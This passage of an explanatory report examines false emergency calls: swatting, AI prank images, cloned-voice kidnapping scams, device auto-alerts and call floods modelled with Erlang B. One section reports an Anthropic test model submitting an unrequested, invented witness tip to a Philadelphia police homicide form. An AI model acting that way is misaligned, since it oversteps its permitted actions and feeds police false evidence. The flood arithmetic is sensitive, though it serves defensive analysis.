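| Call claiming credit for the Greene hoax, August 2022 | Description in a police report | Probable | Not shown |
| Torswats, 2022–24 | Recordings, a police statement and coverage of court records | Confirmed for some calls | Not shown |
| More than 500 US schools, 2022–23 | Journalists' review of recordings and police records | Unlikely, though the caller may have altered his voice | Not shown |
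| Pennsylvania schools, March 2023 | Belief of the authorities | Probable | Asserted |
| Purgatory, August 2025 | Researchers heard some calls as they happened | No sign of one | No sign of it |
| Ransom call, March 2026 | Intelligence report, with no method given | Probable | Asserted |

There is no public proof in any of these cases that the caller used generative AI or that a voice agent held the conversation by itself. But these are only a few of the hoaxes. The Alliance counts more than 850 verified swatting calls to schools in the 2023–24 school year alone, and nobody has published a study of the voices in all of them.

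### What call takers reported in a survey

The broadest evidence comes from a survey that APCO and the Public Safety Threat Alliance sent to APCO members and industry contacts. The survey covered swatting over the previous year and received 766 responses between 4 December 2025 and 30 January 2026.

| Answer | Number | Share of 766 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 swatting incidents in a year | 473 | 62% |
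| 6 to 10 incidents | 100 | 13% |
| More than 10 incidents | 68 | 9% |
| No incidents | 65 | 8% |
| Unable to count incidents | 60 | 8% |
| Caller ID spoofing makes verification difficult | 549 | 72% |
| VoIP makes verification difficult | 466 | 61% |
| AI-generated voices encountered | 262 | 34% |
| No central body tracks the centre's swatting data | 277 | 36% |
| A national threat database is needed | 445 | 58% |

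Of the respondents, 641 (84 per cent) reported at least one incident. The share of all American emergency call centres that had one may be lower, because the survey was voluntary and people who had dealt with swatting probably had more reason to answer. The published method gives no response rate, so it is unclear how many people ignored the reminders.

It is also unclear how many centres the answers represent. The Alliance treats each response as coming from a different centre, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 "public safety communications professionals". If several worked at the same centre, the survey counted some incidents more than once. Even if they all worked at different centres, the survey would cover only about 15 per cent of the country's roughly 5,100 centres.

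The figure of 262 for AI-generated voices is even harder to interpret, because it could count calls or respondents. The Alliance calls these "instances", which suggests individual calls. But the comparable figures for spoofing and VoIP count respondents, so the 262 may too, and the percentage in the table is based on that reading. If so, about a third of respondents thought they had encountered an AI-generated voice, but the figure doesn't show how many such calls each of them heard.

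If the 262 really are calls, it is possible to put a rough upper limit on their share of the total. The lowest number of incidents consistent with the answers is:

(473 × 1) + (100 × 6) + (68 × 11) = 1,821

About 14 per cent of the incidents (262 of 1,821) reportedly involved synthetic voices. This figure assumes the respondents' counts are accurate and excludes any incidents at the 60 centres that could not count them. The true number of incidents was probably higher, which would make the share of reportedly synthetic voices lower.

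Both readings depend on people recognising a synthetic voice. According to the Alliance, call takers noticed a robotic tone, a flat cadence or unusual phrasing. But a poor connection can make a human voice sound robotic, someone reading from a script may speak flatly, and someone speaking a second language may phrase things unusually. A voice changer or an old text-to-speech program could also lead a call taker to report AI, and all of these would make 262 too high.

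Good synthetic voices would instead lead to an undercount. These signs are most obvious in poor speech software, so a call taker who relies on them will miss the most convincing voices. Some respondents may also have been managers who did not hear the calls themselves, and busy centres may not have kept a record.

A simple calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Let *t* be the true share of hoax calls with a synthetic voice, *s* the share of those calls that call takers recognise, and *f* the share of human-voiced hoaxes that they mistake for synthetic ones. The share they report is then:

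reported share = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*

If call takers report 14 per cent of voices as synthetic and recognise half of all synthetic voices, the true share depends on how often they mistake human voices for synthetic ones. The true share is 10 per cent if they mistake 10 per cent of human voices, 25 per cent if they mistake 2 per cent, and could be zero if they mistake 14 per cent. These error rates are invented for illustration, because the survey did not measure how often call takers recognise synthetic voices or misjudge human ones. The 262 reports are a reason to examine recordings of hoax calls, but they cannot establish how common synthetic voices are.

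The survey is more useful for comparing the problems that call takers notice. If the 262 are respondents, more than twice as many complained of spoofed numbers as reported AI-generated voices. That difference may partly reflect what is easiest to notice, since it is often simple to check afterwards whether a number belongs to somebody else, while a convincing synthetic voice may give a call taker no reason to suspect anything. The survey covers a single period, so it cannot show whether AI-generated voices are becoming more common.

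### Why investigators rarely prove that a voice was synthetic

Prosecutors usually have little reason to prove how a hoaxer produced a voice. Filion was charged with transmitting a threat to injure another person across state lines, which would have been the same crime in his natural voice. Prosecutors charged him over only four threats out of more than 375 calls, explaining in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Filion* (2025) that there were too many to charge them all. He pleaded guilty, so there was no trial at which an expert might have examined the recordings.

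Investigators could also settle the question by looking for speech software on a suspect's computer, asking a speech company for its customer records or comparing the call with audio files the suspect had saved. But all of these require them to find the suspect first, and for most hoaxes the centre has only a recording and a doubtful phone number.

Reports of hoaxes often go no further than the local police. In the survey, 598 respondents said they reported swatting to local investigators, but only 152 notified the FBI and 99 notified state homeland security offices. Centres also lack a shared definition of swatting, so they may file the same kind of hoax as a false alarm, misuse of emergency lines or "terroristic harassment". The Alliance warns that a hoaxer could therefore call five neighbouring counties from the same number without any of them connecting the calls until after armed police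 had arrived.

This helps to explain why 445 respondents wanted a national database. Such a database could link calls that share a number, a script or a voice, and give researchers a better count of hoaxes. It would not alone show how many used AI. If centres only ticked a box whenever a voice sounded robotic, the database would repeat the survey's errors on a larger scale. To identify AI calls, centres would also need to preserve the recordings, and investigators would need to add what they later found on suspects' devices.

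## False reports from deceived callers, devices and AI agents

Besides deliberate hoaxes, call takers may receive false reports from people fooled by an AI-made picture or voice, and from phones, watches and cars that dial 911 when their sensors wrongly detect a crash or a fall. In July 2026, an AI agent sent the police a false murder tip that nobody had asked for.

### Pictures of an intruder

In autumn 2025 a prank spread on social media in which people sent relatives AI-made pictures of a homeless man in their home. The pictures showed him at the door, eating in the kitchen or lying in a bed. The sender often claimed the man had said he was an acquaintance, or had asked for food or to come in, according to The Nightly's *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder*, a reprint of a New York Times story. The sender then posted the relative's reaction online.

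Some relatives called the police, including a mother in Fountain, Colorado, who dialled 911 on 15 October after her daughter sent her a picture of a man in their home. The city sent ten officers and several detectives, according to Particle.news' *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI ‘Homeless Man’ Prank Triggers False Burglary Call*. They were about to force their way in when the daughter admitted the prank, as KOAA's *Fountain Police Department warns parents of new social media prank* reports.

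Police elsewhere received similar calls. NewsNation's *What is the ‘AI homeless man prank’?* cites reports of false intruders in at least four states. Particle.news' *Police Warn Viral AI 'Homeless Intruder' Prank Is Triggering Real 911 Calls* mentions two in Round Rock, Texas, and a 999 call to Dorset Police in England. The prank was wasting police time in Ireland by early October, according to news coverage collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025). These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of schools that swatters have targeted, and nobody has published a full count.

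The evidence that AI was involved is much better here than for most swatting calls, because the Fountain police had the image and the sender admitted the prank. Before generative AI, faking such a photograph took some skill. Greg Gogolin, a professor of cyber security at Ferris State University in Michigan, told NewsNation that faking images is "frustratingly easy", and wrote a face-swapping program in a couple of hours to demonstrate it.

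A prank like this can end as badly as a swatting call, since the officers who arrive expect to find a burglar. The police in Yonkers, New York, warned that they might rush into a home before anyone told them it was a joke. The threat of punishment is less useful here because the person who made the picture may never have wanted the police to come. Massachusetts can imprison someone for up to two and a half years for knowingly sending emergency services to a fake incident, but a mother who believes the picture doesn't know the incident is fake, and a daughter who only wanted to frighten her mother could say she didn't knowingly send anyone.

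Several police departments asked people to check suspicious pictures with their families before calling 911. Doing so would have prevented the Fountain call if the daughter had told the truth when asked. The advice is riskier if the intruder is real, because it delays the call and a ringing phone could reveal somebody who is hiding.

### Kidnapping calls that reach the police

Fraudsters were phoning families about fake kidnappings long before software could clone a voice, relying on a stranger's screams and the family's panic. A cloned voice may make the story more convincing, and families who believe the story may call 911, whether or not they pay the ransom.

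In Lawrence, Kansas, in November 2025, a woman received a call that displayed her mother's phone number. The caller said someone was threatening her mother with a gun, and the woman heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother's. According to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police*, officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace and then saw it start to move. They made a high-risk stop of the car, the kind police use when they think the people inside may be dangerous. The mother was safe, and the driver had nothing to do with the scam.

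The woman told the police what she had heard, and the phone's location was accurate. A phone leaving a workplace in a car is also what the police would expect to see in a kidnapping, so checking the location made the false story look more likely. The same check might have exposed an ordinary swatting call.

On 17 July 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a call showing their daughter's name and number. A voice like hers said that she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in Jefferson City, unaware of the call. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615* records no payment or arrest.

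It is safer to treat the use of AI as suspected in both cases, although the authorities in both places said that the scammers had used it. Axios does not mention any test of the voice in Lawrence, and the database describes the use of AI in Boone County as alleged. The daughter in Lawrence heard only a voice in the background, and a frightened person might mistake almost any distressed woman's voice for her mother's. Jake Becchina, a spokesman for the Kansas City police, told Axios that any of these scams could be using AI, but that no victim had reported knowing that the voice was artificial.

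Proving the use of AI may be even harder in these cases than in swatting. Emergency call centres record their calls, so they have a sample of the voice a swatter used. Kidnapping scammers call private phones, and most people do not record their calls. Unless the police catch the scammer, their only evidence of the voice may be the victim's memory.

The Boone County Sheriff's Office called the incident "swatting", although the scammer seems to have wanted to get money from the family rather than to send armed police to an address. The difference matters for prevention because a centre can look for signs of a swatter in the calls it receives, but this scammer never called the centre. The person who did call had a real phone number and a human voice, and gave an honest account of a terrifying call.

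### Phones, watches and cars that call by themselves

Some devices can call 911 automatically. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* describes phones and watches that do this when their sensors detect movement typical of a fall or crash. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a newer feature on Google's smartwatch that calls for help when it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped.

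These devices generally give the owner a chance to cancel before they call. For example, if the owner of an Apple Watch does not respond after a hard fall, the watch calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message about the fall and its location. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have also had to include eCall, which dials 112 after a serious crash, sends the car's location as data and opens a voice line between the call taker and the people inside.

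A sensor measures only movement or blood flow, so a dropped phone or a loose watch can set off a false alert. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, dispatchers received more than 300 accidental 911 alerts in one weekend in 2023, or about one every ten minutes. Route Fifty does not say which features caused them. Many phones also call for help when someone presses a side button several times, so the total may include button presses in pockets as well as sensor errors.

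Call takers have to check each watch alert because they cannot assume that it is accidental. If each check took two minutes, 300 alerts would take ten hours of work over the weekend. A check does little harm when a call taker is free, but when every call taker is busy, it may keep someone with a real emergency waiting.

Automatic alerts can also bring help to someone who collapses alone at home, cannot dial 911 and might otherwise not be found for hours. The Waukesha figure counts only accidental alerts, so it does not show what share of all alerts were false or how many lives the devices save. Most people would probably think the ten hours well spent if one more alert that weekend had come from a person whose heart had stopped, but not if a whole year of such weekends produced no genuine alerts. To judge the devices properly, centres would need to record the outcome of every automatic alert.

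Route Fifty also reports an estimate that internet-connected devices and AI assistants would generate 33 per cent of emergency calls by 2026. That would be about 71 million calls a year, or nearly 40 a day for the average centre, based on the FCC's count of 216.3 million voice calls in 2023. Route Fifty does not explain where the estimate came from, so it is not good evidence that automatic calls have become this common. Brandon Abley, chief technology officer of NENA, raised the more immediate problem that call takers may not have the training or procedures to handle an automated call.

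Training matters because call takers can mistake a genuine device call for a poor hoax. A recording that ignores questions is usually a reason to suspect swatting, since a real witness could answer. But a genuine alert from a watch can sound the same, because the watch repeats its message and an unconscious wearer cannot reply.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At about 11.30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about a real killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

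The tip read like a message from a cautious witness. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and named a street from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page did not describe a suspect. The tip also asked the police to get in touch, but Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the model left no name or contact details.

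A detective might have noticed these faults, but no detective saw the tip. The police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. This does not show that the spam filter can recognise a false tip, because a frightened real witness might also send a short, vague message with no name. The public accounts do not explain why the filter marked this one as spam.

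Nobody noticed the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must do everything necessary to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

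Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But the instructions, as the company acknowledged, "did not rule out form submissions", so the model could send the police false evidence in a murder case while following almost every rule. Whether the tip broke the rule against destructive submissions depends on how one reads "destructive", but the rule evidently did not stop the model from sending it.

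Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. In addition to the tip, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to a New York Times report cited by Stan. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

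That is a fair description of what happened in Philadelphia, largely because the tip went to a form for unsolved murders. Tips sent there can wait until morning, and the site could set this one aside without anyone reading it. A 911 centre has to act at once. If an agent with access to a phone made the same mistake on an emergency line, the police could be at somebody's door within minutes, and the company would not have weeks to find the error in its logs.

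Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it was confident its monitoring could catch such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. According to Stan, White House officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Prompt notice would help the police correct their records, but it would come too late if a crew had already been sent out.

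A stricter rule could forbid agents to contact the police or emergency services at all. This would not hinder a test on random websites, since no such test needs to reach them. But if people used the assistant at home, a complete ban would block a true report when its owner collapsed or asked it to call an ambulance. A rule that let an agent call only at its owner's request would have prevented the Philadelphia tip, but it would not help an owner who was unconscious. A fall detector has the same weakness if the owner must confirm every call.

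### Why a synthetic voice does not make a report false

Whether a voice is synthetic and whether a report is true are separate questions. All four combinations occur:

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Human voice** | A witness describes a real fire | A mother believes a fake picture of an intruder |
| **Synthetic or recorded voice** | A watch reports that its owner has had a bad fall | A watch reports a fall that did not happen, or a swatter uses speech software |

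The true reports in the bottom row also include calls from people who cannot speak and use a machine to speak for them. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag all of these reports along with the swatters' calls. It would not flag the calls from the families in Fountain, Lawrence and Boone County, because the callers' voices were human. Any synthetic voice in the kidnapping cases was on an earlier call that the centre never heard.

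In an invented example, a centre receives 200 calls with a synthetic or recorded voice in one month. Ten are hoaxes, 180 are accidental alerts from devices, and ten are alerts from devices whose owners are badly hurt. The detector finds all 200. Although 95 per cent of them are false, 5 per cent are real emergencies. That is about five times the threshold for sending a crew in the earlier example of a reported shooting, so the centre should respond to these calls unless it has some other way to identify the false ones.

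Tests of honesty have a similar limit. The mother in Fountain could have given her real name, called from her own phone and answered every question truthfully. Calling her back would have confirmed only her identity. It is more useful to ask callers how they know what they are reporting. "I can see him in the kitchen" is better evidence of an intruder than "my daughter sent me a photo", although the second caller may be just as frightened and honest. A second-hand report may still warrant sending help, since many genuine callers also report what someone else has told them. But officers can learn from the answer, before they break down a door, that nobody they have spoken to has seen the man.

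## How a flood of calls keeps genuine callers from getting through

Asking callers how they know what they are reporting keeps a call taker and a phone line busy for longer. If enough calls arrive together, genuine callers get a busy tone or wait on hold. The longer each hoax call lasts, the fewer it takes to cause this, and voice agents could make the calls last longer.

### Where calls pile up

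Guri and colleagues explain that on the older US network, a 911 call can be blocked or delayed at each step between the carrier and the call taker. If every line from the carrier to the selective router is busy, the carrier's switch tries a second router if it has one and otherwise drops the call. If every line from the router to the centre is busy, the router passes the call to another centre or gives the caller a busy tone. If a line is free but every call taker is busy, the caller waits.

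Even a rejected call occupies the line between carrier and router while the equipment tries to connect it. The attempt takes about a tenth of a second with newer signalling equipment and 3.9 seconds with the oldest. A large enough flood can therefore block a router with calls that never reach a centre.

Emergency call centres may have room for few waiting callers. In a 2008 survey of North Carolina that Guri and colleagues analysed, only 67 per cent of centres had more lines than call taker positions, and those could hold an average of 1.4 waiting callers. In the others, including all three in Charlotte, callers got a busy tone whenever every call taker was busy. In 86 per cent of the state's call taker positions, the person answering calls also sent out crews, so a long hoax call could delay help even for someone who had already got through.

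Callers who can wait often hang up instead. At Jeffcom, an emergency call centre in Colorado, callers abandoned 5.1 per cent of emergency calls in July 2026, about three-quarters of them in less than ten seconds (Jeffcom, 2026). July is always the centre's busiest month. Because normal traffic includes so many short calls, a centre can't treat each one as a sign of an attack.

Busy days are also fairly common without an attack. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *911 Call Taking During High Demand* (2024) found that call volumes in Austin, Texas, exceeded the normal range on 30 days in two years. Callers generally waited longer when volumes were higher, but low volumes did not guarantee quick answers.

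### Why the length of a call matters

Telephone engineers measure demand as offered load, the number of calls arriving per hour multiplied by the average time each call occupies a line, in hours. The unit is the erlang, and one erlang is enough to keep one line busy all the time. Sixty one-minute calls an hour make one erlang, and so do twenty three-minute calls.

The Erlang B formula gives the chance that a caller finds every line busy. If *A* is the offered load in erlangs and *N* the number of lines, the chance is:

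*B* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + *A*³/3! + … + *A*ᴺ/*N*!)

Here *N*! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *N*. Each term after the division sign is proportional to how often a given number of lines is busy, from none up to all *N*. The term before the sign is the one for all *N* lines busy, so *B* is the share of the time when a new caller cannot get through.

Suppose a centre has ten lines, with a call taker for each, and receives 100 genuine calls an hour that last two minutes on average. The table shows how different hoax calls would affect it.

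| Hoax calls added per hour | Total offered load | Genuine callers who find every line busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 erlangs | 0.17% |
| 100 calls of six seconds | 3.50 erlangs | 0.23% |
| 100 calls of three minutes | 8.33 erlangs | 13.7% |
| 3,000 calls of six seconds | 8.33 erlangs | 13.7% |

A hundred six-second calls take up ten minutes of line time in total, and genuine callers would hardly notice. A hundred three-minute calls take up five hours of line time in every hour, and about one genuine caller in seven gets a busy tone. Guri and colleagues cite a NENA standard that no more than one call in 100 should go unanswered. The centre easily meets this standard in the first two cases but misses it badly in the others.

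To do the same damage with six-second calls, a hoaxer would have to make 3,000 an hour, or almost one a second. Staff would notice that within a minute or so. They might take much longer to notice 100 callers an hour who each described a different emergency and answered questions about it.

The ability to hold several conversations at once matters more here than the sound of the voice. One person using a disguised voice can still occupy only one line at a time. Even if that person never hung up, the invented centre would have nine lines left, and only about 0.5 per cent of genuine callers would find them all busy. Five voice agents that never hung up would leave five lines, and about 14 per cent of genuine callers would find them all busy.

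A synthetic voice that can converse has the largest advantage over a recording in a well-staffed centre, where call takers answer quickly and can hang up on one. If no call taker is free, even a silent call can hold a line until someone answers. CISA's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks*, a case study of one centre, warns that call takers may be reluctant to hang up on a 911 call for fear of the consequences, and it advises centres to set rules for nuisance calls.

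The formula is only a rough guide to a real emergency. It applies when calls arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, but a motorway crash can produce a dozen calls in a minute. It also leaves out waiting on hold and treats every line as having someone to answer it. Only the average call length affects the result.

The least realistic assumption is that callers who get a busy tone give up. People in a real emergency call again, which adds to the load. If 85 per cent of blocked genuine callers tried again, at times as random as their first attempts, the chance of a busy tone in the three-minute example would rise from about 14 to 16 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of genuine callers would never get through, but others would lose time redialling. In practice people redial within seconds, when the hoax calls are probably still in progress, so the true figures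 would be worse.

### A simulated flood in North Carolina

In 2016, Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel simulated a much larger flood of calls from mobile phones controlled by an attacker. They modelled most of North Carolina's 911 network using the 2008 survey. Their model had 20 selective routers, 188 centres and 775 call taker positions, which handled about 23,000 calls a day. The flood began in the busiest hour, when centres are usually fully staffed.

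The researchers assumed that each hoax call would last about six seconds, long enough for a call taker to ask what the emergency was and listen for a few seconds. They also assumed that a genuine caller who got a busy tone would redial 85 per cent of the time, after 20 seconds on average.

When 6,000 phones flooded 911 with calls, about 20 per cent of landline callers and 50 per cent of mobile callers never got through, even after four or five attempts each. In Charlotte, which reserved no lines for landline callers, about 80 per cent of all callers failed to get through. Genuine callers redialled so often that they made 2.6 times as many calls as usual. Those who did get through had called three times on average and were delayed by between 45 seconds and three minutes.

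Six-second calls were enough in this case because there were almost eight phones for every call taker position and each phone kept calling. The paper mentions that recorded or synthetic speech could make a hoax take longer to recognise, but the simulation used only six-second calls. Its results therefore show the effect of call volume, without measuring how much a convincing voice would add.

A flood of 50,000 phones blocked nearly 90 per cent of mobile callers. Adding phones beyond about 25,000 did not make it harder for landline callers to get through, because some centres reserved lines for them. Those lines would help fewer people today, when 87 per cent of the state's 911 calls come from mobiles.

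With the newer signalling equipment, calls from 6,000 phones also overloaded 37 per cent of the routers, which affected 45 per cent of callers. With the oldest equipment, they overloaded 87 per cent of the routers. One router served 64 centres, covering about 31 per cent of the population, and 83 per cent of centres were connected to only one router.

The paper understates the size of the simulated attack by printing a fraction as a percentage. It gives 6,000 phones as 0.0006 per cent of the state's population of 9.2 million, but the correct figure is about 0.07 per cent, or one phone for every 1,500 residents. The national estimate has the same error. In that simulation, 200,000 phones made a third of callers give up, and they amount to about 0.06 per cent of the population, not 0.0006 per cent.

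These results are mainly of historical interest. The survey data are 18 years old, and many places have since replaced some of the equipment. The researchers tested their phone software only on a small laboratory network. Their national simulation gave each state a single router because they had no router data. The findings about redialling are probably the most likely to still hold, since people in danger will presumably keep calling on any network.

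### Floods that have happened

Many of the documented attacks hit non-emergency lines. In early 2013, callers claiming to collect payday loans demanded $5,000 from emergency call centres, supposedly for debts owed by former employees or people who had never worked there. If a centre did not pay, a stream of calls tied up its lines. APCO International's *UPDATED BULLETIN-TDoS Attacks* reported dozens of attacks on centres' non-emergency lines. The attacks came and went over several hours, could resume weeks later, and brought enough calls to spill over to a backup site.

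The Department of Homeland Security's note *Cyber Criminals Combine Tactics for Extortion* (2013) reports that by October the government knew of more than 200 attacks on the phone systems of public bodies. A state legislative office received about 100 calls a minute. Calls to a Coast Guard ship lasted one to 15 minutes each and completely disrupted its phone service.

These attacks are the best evidence that a flood of calls does not need AI. At 100 calls a minute, even six-second calls would add ten erlangs to the hypothetical centre's load, and about 35 per cent of genuine callers would get a busy tone. Criminals advertised floods at prices ranging from $20 a day to $30 an hour. A voice agent would have to be very cheap to compete on price, so its main appeal to attackers would be that call takers could not easily dismiss its calls.

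A scam can also flood a phone line even when nobody seems to intend to block it. The non-emergency line of Howard County, Maryland, normally received 300 to 400 calls a day, then suddenly began receiving 2,500. Genuine callers could not get through, and the county had to turn the numbers off, according to Axios' *How a phone scam tied up a Maryland police call center* (2019). Investigators traced the problem to someone exploiting a loophole in the international phone system.

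The centre in CISA's case study faced attacks nearly every day in 2020 and 2021, sometimes a dozen or more in a day. The caller connected several call takers to the same call, which could occupy up to six of them. They often heard ringing or a recorded message, but sometimes a person talking or background noise. Because the sound was unclear, they asked questions and stayed on the line. Eventually they recognised one another's voices and realised the call was malicious.

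Of the documented attacks, this one most resembles what a voice agent might do, because the attackers kept call takers on the line longer by making the calls seem human, using only unclear audio. A voice agent could answer the call takers' questions, giving them less reason to hang up. CISA does not attribute any of the voices to speech software, and the centre never traced the calls.

Attackers have since found ways to reach 911 lines directly, according to CISA's *Protect Your ECC from TDoS* (2024), a poster for emergency call centres. Earlier, in October 2016, an Arizona teenager shared a web link that made iPhones call 911 repeatedly. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that people clicked it 1,849 times. The call centre in the city of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes, and the sheriff's office said it was in "immediate danger of losing service to their switches."

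Four law enforcement agencies received more than 300 of these calls over three days, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering*. The calls would have been easy to absorb if they had been evenly spread, but one centre received a hundred within minutes, which was hard to absorb. The teenager pleaded guilty to computer tampering and received three years' probation.

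Two people died in Dallas in March 2017 after callers seeking help for them struggled to get through to 911, although nobody is known to have attacked the system. A man said it took him 20 minutes to get through after his husband stopped breathing. A babysitter was put on hold during each of three calls about a baby who had fallen from a bed. Officials blamed phantom calls from T-Mobile phones for the long waits, which may have slowed the response, according to the Associated Press report *‘Ghost Calls’ from T-Mobile Cause Dallas 911 Delays; 2 Die* (2017). They gave this explanation within days of the deaths, so it is weak evidence about the cause, but the waits show the danger to callers when lines or staff run out.

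Other floods start by accident. *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks* (2017), guidance from MS-ISAC, a US centre that shares security information among state and local governments, gives the example of scammers whose text message mistakenly told people to call 911. In Utah in 2014, a disabled man used a disconnected mobile phone as a music player without realising that it was calling 911. The phone made more than 4,000 calls in under a week, at times three or four a minute, according to Police Magazine's *Dispatchers Plagued by Thousands of Annoying Calls to 911* (2014).

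One person can also make hundreds of calls by hand. In 2023, deputies in San Bernardino County, California, arrested a man they accused of calling about 7,000 times in nearly four months, according to CBS News' *Rialto man arrested for harassing Sheriff's Department*. They said his calls had kept staff from responding quickly to real emergencies. In Colorado, police in Pueblo arrested a man over more than 150 calls on 8 January 2026, according to East Idaho News' *Colorado man arrested after police say he made over 150 emergency calls*. That August, police in Colorado Springs accused another man of making more than 280 calls in a day to overwhelm the system, according to *Colo. Man Accused of Calling 911 Nearly 300 Times Arrested After Standoff* (2026).

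Even a person who calls 280 times a day makes only about 12 calls an hour. If each lasted a minute, they would add 0.2 erlangs, about as much as the hundred six-second calls in the table. One such caller with one phone can wear out the staff of a small centre but is unlikely to block a large centre.

### Central Texas, August 2024

The largest recent flood of calls with detailed public records hit the Austin area on Sunday, 4 August 2024. The Capital Area Council of Governments (CAPCOG) runs the 911 network there, which serves 31 centres in ten counties, according to Talk1370's *Sunday's regional 911 issues caused by telephony denial of service attack*. Calls to Austin's centre more than tripled. Ten days later, a CAPCOG official told its board that calls to the Round Rock police and the Travis County sheriff had risen by more than 1,000 per cent. The minutes are in CAPCOG's *CAECD Board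 of Managers Agenda* (2024).

CAPCOG gave different accounts of the motive. At first it called the flood random but said its purpose was to overload call takers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Issues with Central Texas 911 lines caused by 'random attack'*. The official later told the board that the flood was part of a constant attack in which the attackers always look for numbers to use, not a deliberate attack on the region. The later account seems more likely because the calls contained either information about a website or silence, and someone trying to keep call takers busy would probably have used more engaging content.

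Accounts also differ on how much harm the flood did. The official said the flood had not blocked any genuine 911 calls, although centres needed more staff to keep up. FOX 7 Austin reported that some people could not reach 911. Austin's mayor said calls were getting through, but dispatchers had trouble hearing callers, location information was missing and some calls were going to other centres. In Hays County, the normal 911 lines were down for almost seven hours while a backup line carried the calls, according to the San Marcos Record's *Regional outage caused 911 issue over weekend*. Some of this disagreement may be about what it means to get through, since a call can be connected on the network even if the call taker cannot hear the caller or see where they are.

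None of the floods described here is known to have used generative AI voices. The Arizona calls were hang-ups, the Texas calls were recordings or silence, and the extortionists of 2013 used large numbers of automated calls. There is some evidence of AI in single calls. *Unified 911 Now Blocks AI and Robo Prank Calls*, from the Philippines' Department of the Interior and Local Government, reports that a government official said an AI-generated report had been received and that the national 911 system now filters out such calls. It also reports that prank and abandoned calls fell 98.3 per cent after September 2025, but that figure covers all such calls, with or without AI, so it doesn't show how many used AI.

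Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reported for NPR that swatters in the United States increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make believable emergency calls. If so, swatters are already using the technology needed to hold a call taker's attention. Using it in a flood of calls would also require many phone lines.

### Passing calls to other centres

When a centre is full, a neighbouring centre can answer some of its calls. The older network sends these calls along routes that engineers set up in advance. NG911 makes more routes available, and CISA recommends it partly because a centre that loses one route can receive calls through another. How much rerouting helps depends on the size of the flood.

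Suppose a second centre, identical to the invented one, is nearby. Hoaxers make three-minute calls to the first centre only. The two centres can keep their calls separate or share all 20 lines and call takers.

| Hoax calls per hour | Busy tones at the target, separate | Busy tones at the neighbour, separate | Busy tones at both, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 60% | 0.2% | 32% |

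With 100 hoax calls an hour, sharing calls between the two centres cuts the combined number of genuine calls that get a busy tone from about 14 an hour to fewer than two. With 400 hoax calls an hour, sharing helps people near the first centre get through but makes it harder for people near the second. The number of genuine calls blocked across both centres rises slightly, from about 60 an hour to 63, before anyone redials.

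This explains why CISA's advice can look contradictory. CISA advises centres to arrange backup from their neighbours and keep spare capacity for overflow before an attack. If an attack reaches the 911 lines, it advises them to warn those neighbours and have the phone company turn overflow off so that the flood does not spread. But turning it off leaves genuine callers near the target with fewer ways to get help. Our invented centres suggest that the better choice depends on whether the neighbours have enough free staff to absorb the flood, which a supervisor may not know in the first few minutes.

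The attack in Central Texas shows that a newer network does not prevent floods. The region's contract for an NG911 network had taken effect in October 2019, almost five years earlier. The system rerouted the excess calls, which may be why the official could say that no genuine call was denied, but rerouting also spread the flood to more centres. New call-handling equipment at some centres was unaffected. The minutes give no reason for this, so it is hard to tell whether the same equipment would withstand a different flood.

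Overflow can also happen within a single centre, when calls to a full non-emergency line roll over to 911 call takers. The FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* (2021) advises centres to prevent this and isolate their 911 lines. This keeps the 911 lines free, but the call takers may still be busy, because in most centres the same staff answer both kinds of line. A centre under attack must therefore also let some non-emergency calls go unanswered.

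### Running out of crews

False reports can leave a city without enough police even when every phone line is free. A hoax call may occupy a call taker for three minutes and then several crews for an hour or more. In the Villanova hoax, the all-clear came about an hour and a half after the first call.

Suppose the invented centre receives six believable false reports an hour, each lasting three minutes. These calls add only 0.3 erlangs of traffic, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of genuine callers get a busy tone. But if each report occupies four police crews for an hour, the hoaxes require 24 crews. A city with 20 crews on duty would have none left for real emergencies, although nearly all 911 callers would still get an answer straight away.

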